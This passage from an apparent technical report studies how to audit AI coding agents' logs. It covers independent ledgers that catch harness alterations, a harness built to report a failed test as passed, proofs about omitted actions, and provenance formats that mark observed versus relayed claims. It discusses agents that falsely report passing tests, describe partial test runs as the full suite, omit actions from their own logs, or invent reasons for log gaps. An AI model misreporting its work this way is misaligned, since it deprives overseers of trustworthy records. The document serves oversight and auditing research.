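To settle this, they fixed every rule and exemption before collecting the GPT-5.5 runs in November. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It reported omissions in 15 of the 84, but SWE-agent really had dropped those tool calls. Zero false alarms in 84 records is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%, and perhaps more, since the runs share the same fourteen tasks.

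To test whether the program raised no false alarms only because it was too lenient, Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, and the program flagged all 199. They also had a model that knew the rules try to add false entries undetected, which exposed a weakness. After they repaired it, every attempt in a second round failed.

The GPT-5.5 test covered three of the five harnesses. The researchers later added the other two, cline and opencode, under the same rules. The program found 52 of 56 alterations and again raised no false alarm in 56 unaltered records. Five of those 52 depend on how the researchers decided afterwards to decode opencode's database, because their registered script could not read it properly.

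The overhead looks modest. The logging program typically delayed each model call by about a millisecond. The ledger needs about 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks, though the researchers' version used 2.78 times as much because it stored some files more than once.

Having a model read the ledger worked much less well than comparing it by program. With the ledger, the rate at which models named the fault barely changed on the original runs, and it fell by six points for Claude Sonnet 5 on the GPT-5.5 runs. The study did not test whether models could find alterations when given the ledger.

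### A failed test that the harness reported as a pass

A log of model traffic has a weakness if the harness gives false information to the model as well as the reader. Dai and colleagues created this case with another harness, mini-swe-agent. They modified it so that when the task's test failed, it replaced the output with a passing summary and set the exit status to zero before either reached the model or the record.

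The model-side log then contained the false pass. The log was an accurate copy of what the harness had sent the model, but its entry on whether the tests passed was only a relayed claim from a source that had misreported the result. The machine-side ledger contained the exit code of the test process itself. A program found the contradiction between the log and the ledger in all 11 runs where the harness had a failed test to misreport, and it raised no alarm in 14 normal runs.

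The harness's record and an independent log of the model's traffic both contained "tests passed", but both copies came from the same false message. Without the exit codes, the claim would have looked well supported. Logging both the harness's messages to the model and what happened on the machine exposed the error, because the exit codes did not pass through the harness.

The researchers had predicted that the misinformation would leave the test failing in at least half of the 14 runs, but the model repaired the fault in 12. In the other two, one reader, Claude Sonnet 5, correctly reported from the record alone that the fault remained, but when it also had the ledger, it reported that the agent had fixed the fault. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they suggest that independent logs can mislead a reader who does not distinguish a copied message from an observed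 event.

### Short tasks, five harnesses and one operator

The runs were much shorter than a lot of real agent work. No task lasted more than seven minutes, and the GPT-5.5 runs averaged about eight model calls, whereas a single request to Codex can lead to hundreds of tool calls. In longer runs, a harness has more occasions to shorten or reorganise the conversation. Two of the misleading aider records lacked the output of a summary made for this purpose, so these summaries could well be a common source of omissions in long runs.

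The study also covers only five harnesses and one operator, and the researchers created nearly all of the errors the comparison had to find. The 64 out of 66 figure therefore measures how well the method finds the kinds of alterations the researchers thought of. The SWE-agent gaps are the main evidence that the method also finds errors nobody was looking for.

On the machine side, the ledger contains a process's exit code but not its output, so it could confirm that a test command failed but not how many tests failed.

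The hardest limit is that the comparison assumes an honest operator. The operator runs both the harness and the ledger and could rewrite them to match. In the GPT-5.5 test, the company serving the model had kept its own copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the later cline and opencode runs, it returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, and these also matched. An operator whose contract tells the company to store nothing would have no such copies to show. For actions at an outside service, a receipt signed by that service could provide a similar check.

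## Deciding whether a claim holds when the evidence is mixed

A second account of a run is useful only if someone can decide what to conclude when the accounts disagree or one has a gap. An auditor can apply a fixed rule to reach a verdict, or estimate how probable the claim is. A fixed rule is stricter and harder to manipulate, but it often gives no answer.

### Fixing the claim before reading the records

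Companies say things like "a person approves every external email". Zhao calls such a claim auditable only if someone specifies four things before reading any records:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to settle the claim, who writes each one, and that the auditor can obtain them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test before the audit begins. Zhao adapted the requirements from financial and other assurance work, where an auditor must check that the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained before accepting the job. Fixing everything in advance also stops an operator from choosing a month or a definition to fit the records after seeing them.

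For a claim that every action in scope met a policy, there are three verdicts:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- *Supported*: there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each one complied.
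- *Undecidable*: anything else. The auditor then names the missing record.

Suppose the company with the login page claims that its agent "never releases untested code". An auditable version of that claim might be that every change the agent released in March had a passing result from the build service for that exact version of the code. The build service's signed results and the hosting platform's release log would show whether this was true, but the line "tests passed" in the harness's log would not count as evidence.

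The method also suits claims about evaluations. Zhao cites a set of rules for spotting agents with more permissions than they need, which scored 0.654 out of 1 on a benchmark by the same research group. A trivial rule that flags every agent scored 0.601 and narrowly beat the real rules on two of the six data sources. An auditor who hadn't asked for that comparison in advance could easily have accepted 0.654 as a good result.

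### An email that nobody authorised

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with a constructed case in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm's policy requires a *grant* to cover every email with an attachment that the agent sends outside the firm. A grant is a permission from the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. The claim is that every such email in March 2026 met this policy. The claim is narrower than "a person approves every external email" because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch.

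Three records are relevant to the claim: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of a mail gateway that every external email must pass through. Zhao considers five states of the evidence.

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Claim undecidable, because a configuration does not show what the agent sent |
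| B | Three logs that agree on the recipient and attachment of one email, and a prior approval | This email complied |
| C | A confirmation in the agent's log and a delivery in the gateway's log, but no grant in the server's log | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| D | An email with no grant in the agent's log, and a server log that is missing for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
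| E | A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state C, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, under the account of a user called Alvarez. The audited agent's own interface wrote the entry, so it establishes only that the interface logged a confirmation under that account, not that Alvarez approved the email. A faulty agent could log a click that never happened, or display one recipient and send the email to another.

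IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), an Internet-Draft on agent identity, therefore treats such confirmations as insufficient by themselves. The agent has to turn the confirmation into a grant from the authorization server, which can contact the user separately, for example by phone notification. The verdict concerns only the policy, so Alvarez may still have wanted to send the email. Even a proper grant would not show how well Alvarez understood what they were approving.

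The verdict in state C also holds only if the server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued a grant for this email. If the missing hour from state D fell within that period, the email in state C would be undecidable too.

In state D, a storage migration destroyed part of the server's log. The auditor can't find a grant, but it may have been in the lost part, so reporting a violation would be an error. Zhao recommends reporting the loss as a separate record-keeping failure.

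In state E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. The signature shows who wrote the entries but doesn't show whether any are missing. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route it doesn't log, or the log may have lost the entry. An employee could have sent it, since people share the account. If the gateway had also recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell whether this one came from the agent.

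### Why identical records force the same verdict

Zhao proves that in some situations no rule can do better than to return "undecidable". The proof uses possible histories, each of which is one way the month could have gone, including the records it left. A rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, which lists emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants.

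1. In one possible history, the agent sent only *a* and *b*. The claim is true.
2. In another, the agent also sent *c* without a grant and left it out of the log. The claim is false, but the log is the same.
3. A rule that reads only this log has the same input in both histories, so it must return the same verdict.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A sound rule can only return "undecidable".

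The same argument applies whenever two possible histories leave identical records and the claim is true in only one of them. For example, an agent that ran its tests and one that didn't can both write "tests passed". Even a more capable reader could not tell from the records which history occurred.

It follows from the lemma that one exception can refute a claim about every email. If the gateway shows that the agent sent *c*, and a complete log of grants contains none that covers it, then the claim is false in every history that fits these records. This holds however many other records are missing, because nothing in them could make *c* comply.

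Support is much harder to get. Adding one unauthorised email to any history in which the claim is true changes none of the records if the email leaves no trace in the independent records and the agent omits it from its own log. The lemma then applies, so a sound rule can return "supported" only if some evidence rules out such an email, for example the log of a gateway that no email can bypass. The gateway's log isn't enough if the agent can also use webmail in a browser.

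Signing the agent's log does not change this, because leaving out an email changes neither the signed entries nor an outsider's copy of the latest hash. Dai and colleagues' aider runs had the same result in practice. The argument also applies to approvals, because if only the agent records them, it could produce the same log in a month when nobody approved anything.

### When the record lacks a field

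The lemma also helps to explain the result by Nian and colleagues that one missing field can make a rule undecidable. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to check rule $\pi$, and let $\widehat{F}$ be the set of fields that the log preserves about the relevant steps. The rule is decidable only if

$$F_\pi \subseteq \widehat{F}.$$

This condition fails if a needed field is missing from every entry, however many entries there are. Nian and colleagues concede that the result is not deep, but it is useful to anyone designing a log.

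The result is slightly too strict if read literally. Suppose a rule requires both a human approval and a passing test. If a complete approval log shows that nobody approved the change, the change broke the rule, even if the log has no field for test results. The result holds without exception only for fields that could still change the verdict.

Checking a rule is one of five dimensions in the *Auditable Agents* framework, each corresponding to something an auditor needs to establish after an incident.

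| Dimension | What the auditor asks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database query but not its contents |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | The log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that acted but not the one that delegated the task |
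| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Anyone with access to the database can edit the log unnoticed |

A log can do well on one measure and badly on a closely related one. A log that lists every tool call but none of the arguments has perfect coverage, yet an auditor can reconstruct almost nothing from it. Later work can't fully repair such gaps. An analyst may be able to infer which agent wrote a text from its style, but can't recover a field that left no trace. Signing an old log shows only that nobody has changed it since the signing.

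Better records don't have to slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues report that a program that checks each tool call and writes a signed record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. This evidence comes from their own tools, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

### If an independent writer is wrong

Zhao's proofs depend on two strong assumptions: the audited party may omit actions from its log but never invents any, and independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them.

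Logs sometimes record actions the agent did not take. The public HAL records, for example, attributed the grading software's bookings to the agent. This matters in state C, where the gateway identifies only an email account, which people may share, so the finding that the agent sent the email depends on the agent's own log. Relying on that log is reasonable because operators rarely invent evidence against themselves, but a software error could still create a false entry.

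The assumption about independent writers is more doubtful. In Zhao's case, "independent" means that other teams run the server and the gateway, but those teams work for the same firm, which may prefer a clean result. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who noticed a change in their organisation called it positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. Outsiders can also be wrong. The Massachusetts drug laboratory's certificates were unreliable even though the prosecutors did not run it.

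Without this assumption, the lemma still holds, because allowing for errors only adds possible histories. But if any log might be wrong, every set of records fits some history in which the claim is true and another in which it is false, so a sound rule could only return "undecidable".

An auditor can give a conditional verdict, saying that the claim is contradicted if the server's log was accurate and complete. Readers then know which assumption to question. Brandes makes the related point that checking a record of decisions cannot, by itself, establish that the record is true. To go beyond a conditional verdict, an auditor has to judge how likely each writer is to be wrong.

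### How much each report is worth

Bayes' rule combines such judgments. Let $T$ mean that the tests passed and $E$ be a piece of evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(\text{not } T \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid \text{not } T)}.$$

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the tests passed than if they did not. A ratio of 1 means the evidence does not help decide whether they passed.

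The numbers in this example are invented. Before reading the log, an engineer thinks there is a 0.70 probability that the tests for the login repair passed, which gives odds of 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. The agent reports "passed" with probability 0.98 if the tests passed and 0.50 if they did not, a likelihood ratio of 1.96. Its report of "passed" therefore raises the odds to 2.33 × 1.96 = 4.57, or a probability of 0.82. An exit status of zero has probability 0.99 if the tests passed and 0.02 if they did not, a likelihood ratio of 49.5.

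| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.70 |
| The agent says "passed" | 1.96 | 0.82 |
| The same statement and a copy of it, counted as two sources | 3.84 | 0.90 |
| Exit status of zero, without the agent's statement | 49.5 | 0.99 |
| The agent says "passed", but the exit status is not zero | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The third row is wrong because the engineer saw the agent's statement again on a dashboard and multiplied by 1.96 a second time. This raises the probability to 0.90, but nobody has learned anything new about the tests, so the correct figure is still 0.82.

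In the last row, the evidence conflicts. The observed failure outweighs the agent's statement enough that the engineer should be fairly sure the tests did not pass, assuming the two sources make mistakes independently.

The result depends mostly on how often a source reports success when there was none. Most studies of agents' reports instead measure the share of claims that turn out to be wrong. Smyth and colleagues' rate of false claims among incomplete reviews is closer to the rate used in the formula, but it concerns long reviews rather than tests. If an agent falsely reported a pass in 5% of cases where the tests had not passed, its report alone would raise the probability from 0.70 to 0.98. Relayed claims from a reliable agent can therefore be strong evidence.

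Observed claims can also be weak. If the command was `pytest | tee results.txt`, an exit status of zero is almost as likely when the tests fail as when they pass, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

These probabilities apply to one event at a time, so a claim about every event can be doubtful even when each probability is high. Suppose an agent sent 300 emails, and each has an independent 0.99 probability of having been properly approved. The probability that all 300 were properly approved is $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.05.

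### Chains of reports and double counting

The psychologist David Schum spent much of his career studying reasoning of this kind, which he called *cascaded inference* because one or more steps separate the evidence from the conclusion. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, Schum and Martin use different symbols for an event and for testimony about it. They write that confusing the two "has caused no end of difficulties" in earlier studies of witnesses.

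The engineer ultimately wants to know whether the repair closed the security hole, and the agent's report is two steps away from that. Let $H_1$ mean that the repair worked, $H_2$ that it did not, and $D$ that the tests passed. The agent reports a pass with probability $h$ if $D$ is true and $f$ if it is false. If the agent's reporting depends only on the test result, Schum and Martin's formula for the value of the report simplifies to

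$$\Lambda = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)(h - f) + f}{P(D \mid H_2)(h - f) + f}.$$

Suppose the test suite passes for 95% of good repairs and 40% of bad ones. An engineer who saw the tests pass would have a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.40, about 2.4, in favour of the repair being good. If the engineer had only the agent's report that the tests passed, with $h$ = 0.98 and $f$ = 0.50 as before, the ratio would fall to about 1.4.

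Each additional imperfect link weakens the evidence. Suppose a dashboard displays "passed" 99% of the time when the agent said so and 10% of the time when it didn't. The dashboard's value as evidence about the tests is 1.78, compared with 1.96 for the agent's own message. A perfect copy would preserve the 1.96, but no copy can increase it. Schum and Martin conclude that a chain is no stronger than its weakest link when each step depends only on the one before it.

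Schum (1992), in *Hearsay From a Layperson*, divides a single statement into smaller steps. Friedman (1992), in *Infinite Strands, Infinitesimally Thin*, traces the reasoning from the statement to what the speaker believed when making it, then to what the speaker believed at the time of the event, and finally to the event. When a statement has passed through several people, the same doubts apply to each of them.

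Friedman objects that anyone can divide such a chain forever, and that working backwards from the evidence is hard. He suggests comparing stories that run forwards and end with the evidence at hand. For the login repair, one story is that the agent ran the whole suite, saw it pass and said so. In another, the agent ran only the login tests and described them as the whole suite. In a third, it ran no tests. Each story would leave different traces, such as a test command in the harness's log, so comparing them also suggests where to look next.

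#### What a second report adds

When two sources report the same thing, the value of the second is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{second report} \mid T, \text{first report})}{P(\text{second report} \mid \text{not } T, \text{first report})}.$$

Once an agent has said that the tests passed, a dashboard that automatically copies its message will show "passed" whether or not they did. The probability of seeing "passed" on the dashboard is 1 in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the copy adds no evidence. Schum and Martin's version of this formula also covers intermediate cases, such as a witness partly influenced by another. A main agent that skims a subagent's test output before repeating the claim would be one of these.

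People struggle to account for such dependence. Schum and Martin asked 20 students to weigh the evidence in 12 invented criminal cases. In four instances, two similarly credible witnesses reported the same event. When the students gave each witness's testimony a single overall weight, the second witness's testimony counted about as much as the first's. It counted for much less when the students estimated the separate probabilities behind each weight and the researchers combined them by formula.

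Contradictions caused a similar problem. In 57 of 120 judgments about a witness who contradicted an earlier one, the students gave the second witness no weight or treated the testimony as if it agreed with the first. Breaking the judgment into parts corrected this as well. The sample was small, and there is no correct weight to compare the answers with, so the experiment shows inconsistency rather than error. Still, it suggests that an investigator who forms a general impression from five records will probably count some of them twice.

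### Who should bear the doubt when a record is silent

A missing log entry can be evidence that an action didn't happen, depending on how reliable the log is. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 0.70 probability that the agent ran the tests, but the harness's log contains no test command. If the harness misses one command in a hundred, the probability falls to about 0.02. If it misses one in ten, the probability falls to about 0.19. If a disk failure destroyed the whole log, the entry would be missing whether or not the agent ran the tests, so the probability stays at 0.70.

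That last figure applies only if the loss was accidental. Schum and Martin show that a party's failure to produce evidence can reveal as much as testimony. If operators are three times as likely to lose an hour's log when that hour contained a violation, a lost log triples the odds of a violation.

Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty and whether a missing record should ever count as a violation. There is a strong case for making the operator bear it, because the operator chooses what to log and can usually add a missing field easily, while a customer can do neither. If an undecidable verdict had no consequences, an operator with something to hide would benefit from losing the log. The Horizon cases show what can happen when people who cannot see the fault records bear the uncertainty instead.

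But treating every gap as a violation would produce false findings, some of them about individuals. In state D, it would imply that somebody sent an email without approval, when a storage migration may have destroyed the proof of approval. It would also encourage operators to record everything about everyone, which would reduce privacy.

It is better to keep the verdict separate from its consequences. The verdict on the email in state D stays "undecidable", since that is what the evidence supports. The firm can still lose the right to advertise that a person approves every external email, until it can show this again, without anyone having to accuse an employee. A contract can set out such consequences in advance, along with the claim and the decision rule.

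US administrative law offers a precedent for handling thin records. As Brandes explains, when an agency's reasons are too brief for a court to review, the remedy is to get further explanation from the agency. The agency may elaborate on the reasons it gave at the time but may not add new ones. Barring new reasons would be a sensible precaution with AI agents, because a model asked about a gap in its log can always generate a plausible reason.

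The decision also depends on the stakes and on how hard the claim is to check. Before the login repair goes live, the company can treat a missing test result as a failure and run the suite again, which takes minutes and harms nobody if the tests had passed. After the break-in, a new run cannot show what the agent did before the release. If the company kept no record of that, it is fairer to resolve the doubt against the company than against the customer who lost money.

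## How record formats can keep the three kinds apart

The designer of a log format can include a field for the source of each claim. This helps because an auditor usually can't recover the source if the log didn't record it. Two general standards already meet part of this need, and in 2026 several authors proposed formats for AI agents.

### Quotations and primary sources in W3C PROV

PROV is a general vocabulary for describing where data came from. According to Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV as twelve documents on 30 April 2013. Four of them are W3C Recommendations.

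PROV describes entities (such as a file or a sentence), activities (such as a test run) and "agents", which can be people, organisations or programs of any kind. In W3C's *PROV DM*, which defines the data model, attributing an entity to an agent means that the agent bears some responsibility for the entity's existence. If a log attributes "tests passed" to the harness, that means the harness produced the words, but not that it had access to the tests.

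W3C's format has a separate type of link for copied text. In its example, Luc copies a paragraph from Paul's blog. The record attributes the copy to Luc and the blog to Paul, and marks the copy as a quotation from the blog. A log of the login repair could similarly attribute "tests passed" to the dashboard and the closing message to the coding agent, and mark the dashboard's text as a quotation from that message. A reader would then see that the two entries contain only one claim about the tests.

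PROV can also link a work to its *primary source*, which an agent with direct experience of the topic produced at the time, without hindsight. W3C's example is Charles Joseph Minard's map of Napoleon's 1812 march on Russia. The map is not a primary source because Minard published it in 1869, but he probably used the journal of a pharmacist in Napoleon's army, and the map's record can link to that journal.

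W3C made "primary source" a relation between two things because the same document can be primary for one topic and not for another. For example, an agent's closing message is a primary source for what the agent told the user, but a poor one for what the tests did. W3C leaves each field's conventions to determine what counts as primary, so two log designers may well disagree.

Both links are subtypes of a more general link, "derived from". The Python library prov, for instance, stores both as the same kind of record, with different type labels. If a later program drops the label, readers can tell only that one text came from another.

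A provenance record can be wrong, and PROV allows for this with *bundles*. A bundle is a named set of provenance statements that counts as an entity, so other statements can describe who wrote it. In W3C's example, Bob observes the creation of a report and records it in a bundle, and Alice does the same for a second version based on the first. An aggregator merges the two bundles into a third, and a further statement attributes the merged bundle to the aggregator and links it to both originals.

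The merged bundle lists all the statements together without showing which came from Bob and which from Alice, so someone has to keep the originals for readers who want to check. Only W3C's explanatory text mentions that Bob *observed* the report's creation. The formal statement just attributes the bundle to him, and it would be identical if a colleague had told him about the report. PROV is good at preserving a chain of sources, but a designer who wants to separate observed from relayed claims has to add an attribute, which PROV allows.

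### Created and gathered assertions in C2PA

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains Content Credentials, a standard for attaching signed provenance to photos, videos and other media. In February, C2PA (2026) described version 2.3, dated 5 January 2026, as the latest.

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, in the preceding version 2.2, describes a series of statements about a file, such as how someone made or edited it. C2PA calls these statements assertions. The software that assembles them, the "claim generator", wraps them in a package and signs it on behalf of a signer. (C2PA calls the signed package a "claim", a narrower use of the word than in this report.)

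One signature thus covers statements that may have different origins. To separate them, a developer can mark each assertion as "created" or "gathered". *Writing assertions and actions*, a developer guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, defines a created assertion as one "authored directly by the claim generator", such as a note that someone edited a video in a particular program. The guide attributes all created assertions to the signer. The set of created assertions always includes the hash that ties the package to the file. Gathered assertions are those the signing software took from elsewhere.

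This is close to the distinction between a writer's own claims and relayed ones, and it applies to each statement separately, which an agent's log needs. But "created" identifies who made a statement without showing whether they observed what it describes. A photo editor that records a crop it has just carried out creates an assertion from its own observation. If it writes "taken in Lisbon" because the user typed that into a form, it may also count as the author, although it did not observe where the user took the picture.

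Rewording causes a similar problem. If a harness stored the agent's closing message unchanged, the message would count as gathered. If the logging code instead reworded it as its own status line, such as "tests passed", the line could pass as created, and the signer would appear to vouch for a claim that only the agent made.

### Five drafts for agent records

Five Internet-Drafts from July to September 2026 cover records of agent actions. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a general log format. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) and _The evidence.* Family_ (Msebenzi, 2026) each define a signed record of a single action. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) covers evidence that an instruction such as "stop" reached an agent and took effect, but does not prescribe a format. The architecture by Kühlewind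 and Birkholz divides the work of recording among the parties to an action.

All five are individual drafts and have no standing as standards. Internet-Drafts are working documents that their authors can replace at any time, and they lapse after six months. These versions expire between 29 January and 11 March 2027. Sharif and Toraman list the standards track as their intended status, but that is an author's aim, not a decision by the IETF.

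| Draft | Who writes | What the writer can observe | What the author disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | The agent itself, or a separate component such as a gateway | Actions or traffic that reach the recording component | An agent that records itself could omit or alter entries |
| Toraman | The party that admits, refuses or dispatches the action | Its own decision, and the dispatch | Prior approval by a named person, success at the receiving end, any physical effect |
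| Msebenzi | The operator of the agent's software | The action as that software recorded it | The model's identity, the correctness of the output, independence of the signer |
| Abak | The sender, each receiver and any further observer | A stated event, at a stated boundary and time | The truth of what each writer asserts, coverage of every possible path |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | User, agent and outside service, each about itself | For a service, the request as it arrived | Services that refuse to record, collusion among all parties |

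Sharif's draft comes closest to labelling who wrote the record. A session's opening entry can mark the recording as "self" or "independent", and each later entry can identify the component that wrote it. An agent may write its own log if it has no identity or only one it signed itself. Once an outside authority has confirmed the agent's identity, a separate component should write the log.

The "independent" label covers both a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests and a monitoring system that only receives notifications of actions. If the harness sends those notifications, the monitoring system is relaying the harness's account under an "independent" label. Sharif argues that a separate component has no incentive to omit or alter records, but that is doubtful when the same company runs both the agent and the gateway.

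Abak defines an independent observer more strictly, as one whose authority and means of writing the record are outside the control of the party it is supposed to corroborate. Abak adds that independence cannot be inferred from a different process name, service label or signing key alone.

Sharif's format also shows how a correct entry can become false when someone copies only part of it. Every entry records an outcome and when the component wrote the entry. In an entry written before the action, "success" means that the action had permission to proceed, while in one written afterwards it means that the action was completed as intended. A dashboard that copies the outcome without the timing could therefore report that the login repair was released successfully when the entry recorded only permission to release it.

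In Toraman's format, the verdict "EXECUTED" means only that the action was dispatched or attempted. A receipt can contain an approver's name, but the name is only text that the issuer signed. A receipt naming someone who never held a key passes the same checks as one naming the real approver. Toraman requires any checking program that reports on an approval to state that the name is the only evidence for it.

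Msebenzi acknowledges that when an operator signs its own record, later changes to the record can be detected, but dishonesty at the time of signing cannot. The operator must not describe the record as third-party attested, even if it registers the record's latest hash in a public log, because the log holds only what the operator submitted.

### "Tests passed" with a label on every field

Here is the log entry for the login repair as a bare status, in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

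```json
{ "tests": "passed" }
```

The next version, an illustration that is not part of any standard, splits the entry into separate fields. Each field records its value, who wrote it, the writer's position, the claim's source and kind, and a reference to the evidence.

```json
{
  "test_exit_status": {
    "value": 0,
    "writer": "harness",
    "position": "started the test process",
    "source": "test process",
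    "kind": ["observed"],
    "evidence": "run-31/process-7"
  },
  "all_tests_passed": {
    "value": true,
    "writer": "harness",
    "position": "received the model's reply",
    "source": "coding agent",
    "kind": ["relayed"],
    "evidence": "run-31/message-88"
  },
  "build_test_result": {
    "value": "passed",
    "writer": "harness",
    "position": "downloaded the signed statement",
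    "source": "build service",
    "kind": ["relayed", "attested"],
    "evidence": "run-31/statement-7c1e"
  },
  "not_watched": {
    "value": ["test output", "file edits after 14:02"],
    "writer": "harness",
    "position": "read its own settings",
    "source": "logging settings",
    "kind": ["observed"],
    "evidence": "run-31/settings"
  }
}
```

The harness wrote all four fields, so a label identifying only the writer would not have separated them. The second field is relayed because it is about the tests, not the agent's message. The third is both relayed and attested, so its evidence reference has to lead to the complete signed statement.

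A monitor's verdict, such as "the repair is safe", would go in its own field. The field's kind would be "inferred", and its evidence would be the fields the monitor relied on.

#### Labels can be false too

A harness can still label a claim "observed" when it only copied the claim from the agent, much as the Massachusetts chemist certified samples she had not tested.

Good software design can prevent careless mislabeling. Only the code that reads a test process's exit status should be able to label that field "observed", and the code that stores the model's text should only be able to label it "relayed". The model should not be able to set either label. No format can stop an operator from rewriting the code to produce false labels.

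A label makes a false claim easier to expose. If the harness writes "observed, from process 7" instead of just "passed", the entry implies that process 7 existed and that there is a record of it. An investigator can look for that record, or compare the entry with an account from a second writer.

Some labels should come from the reader's side. Toraman argues that a producer who writes "independent" about itself has provided no evidence of independence. The program that checks the record has to work out the relationship between two signers from its own information about who controls which keys. Toraman gives it five possible results:

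- one key signed both records
- the keys differ but belong to one administrative registry
- the signers have separate roles in one organisation
- the signers belong to different organisations
- the relationship is unknown

The comparison has to use the keys themselves, since one key can appear under two names. The default is "unknown". Toraman also advises against offering a result that a program cannot establish, and none of the implementations covered in the draft can establish that two signers belong to different organisations. This part of the draft is advice rather than a testable requirement, but it seems right for any format with a field for independence.

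### Copying claims and recording gaps

Labels belong on fields rather than on whole records, because a reader who sees a single label will apply it to everything under it. In Sharif's format, an entire session can have the label "independent", even though the gateway that recorded it may have copied some values from the agent. Build statements in the SLSA framework have a similar mixture of claims under one signature.

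Copying a claim must never make it stronger. When the dashboard copies the exit status from the harness's log, it should label its own entry "relayed" and name the harness as the source. If someone later reruns the tests, the result is a new claim with its own label and evidence, and the old claim stays unchanged.

Abak applies this rule to programs that pass messages along. They must not merge different outcomes, such as a refusal, a timeout and an unresolved request, into one that a reader could take for something stronger. Suppose the build service times out before it finishes the login tests, and a gateway between it and the harness can report only "failed" or "not failed". The gateway passes on "not failed", and the dashboard displays it as a pass. The claim has become much stronger, although nobody has lied. Abak also requires that combining evidence not strengthen the weakest input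 beyond what someone has verified.

Each copy should also keep a link to the original source, in its original wording. If the link leads to the subagent's message, a reader can discover that "all tests" began as "the login tests". But a link may not lead to the source. Msebenzi's format, for example, has a field for the earlier permission that allowed an action, but the reference software fills it with the hash of the record itself. The field looks like a reference to outside evidence but points back to the same record. Msebenzi discloses this and warns implementers not to rely on the field.

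#### What nobody watched

A log should record what nobody was watching, because an empty field can mean several things. Toraman distinguishes four: the producer made no claim, a claim may exist but the reader has received no acceptable evidence for it, the question doesn't apply to this action, or the reader has evidence that doesn't settle the question.

A default value can't replace these. Someone proposed adding a field for physical completion to Toraman's receipts, with "none" as the default. Toraman rejected this, partly because the default would look the same whether the producer had considered the question or had never heard of it. In the login example, an automatic `"not_watched": []` would be worse than no field, because it would suggest that somebody had checked for gaps and found none.

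Abak calls an entry such as "no acknowledgement had arrived by 14:10" a *negative observation*. It records a limited fact, so it is different from having no entry, but it does not prove that the message never arrived.

Suppose an engineer orders the coding agent and its two subagents to stop, and two of the three confirm that they received the order. Abak treats this as three deliveries. The engineer has to set the list of recipients before looking at the replies, then assign each delivery to exactly one class, so that the counts add up to three, with two confirmed and one unconfirmed. Without the list, the subagent that didn't reply would be missing from the record, which might then read "stop order confirmed". The two confirmations show only that the order arrived, not that either agent stopped.

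Logging failures need entries too. Sharif requires an agent that resumes after a crash to add an entry documenting the gap. Msebenzi requires software to report any failure to record, because a silently lost entry later looks the same as an action that never happened. Msebenzi lets the operator decide whether the agent may continue in the meantime.

#### Will anyone read the labels?

People in a hurry look at the green tick and not at the fields behind it. In a study by Dai and colleagues, models that read agents' records badly overrated the evidence, although they had no labels like these to go by. Labels would spare readers from working out where each claim came from, but only if they look at them.

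It is safer to design the record so that a reader can't get the status without its label. Abak has a similar requirement for summaries of control instructions. Wherever a program displays or exports an overall result, it must also supply the scope of the claim and how well the evidence supports it. For the login repair, the dashboard could show "agent reported: passed" or "build service: passed", but never a plain "passed". Other programs that request the status would also get both the label and the status.

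Programs can also act on labels, and unlike human readers, they don't start to overlook labels they see often. A release system could block any change whose test result is labeled as relayed, so the label would have an effect even if nobody opened the log.

### What EU law requires of logs

Companies that are legally required to keep logs still decide most of these matters themselves. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and supervise its operation. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists the minimum that logs must contain, including the period of each use and the people who verified the results.

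The article does not require a source for each field or a writer outside the harness, so a log containing only the harness's own entries could comply. A coding agent that repairs a login page would usually fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

Sharif's draft gives August 2026 as the date from which these rules apply, but a 2026 amendment postponed that original date. In the negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council both backed December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The amended Act is the best source for the exact dates.

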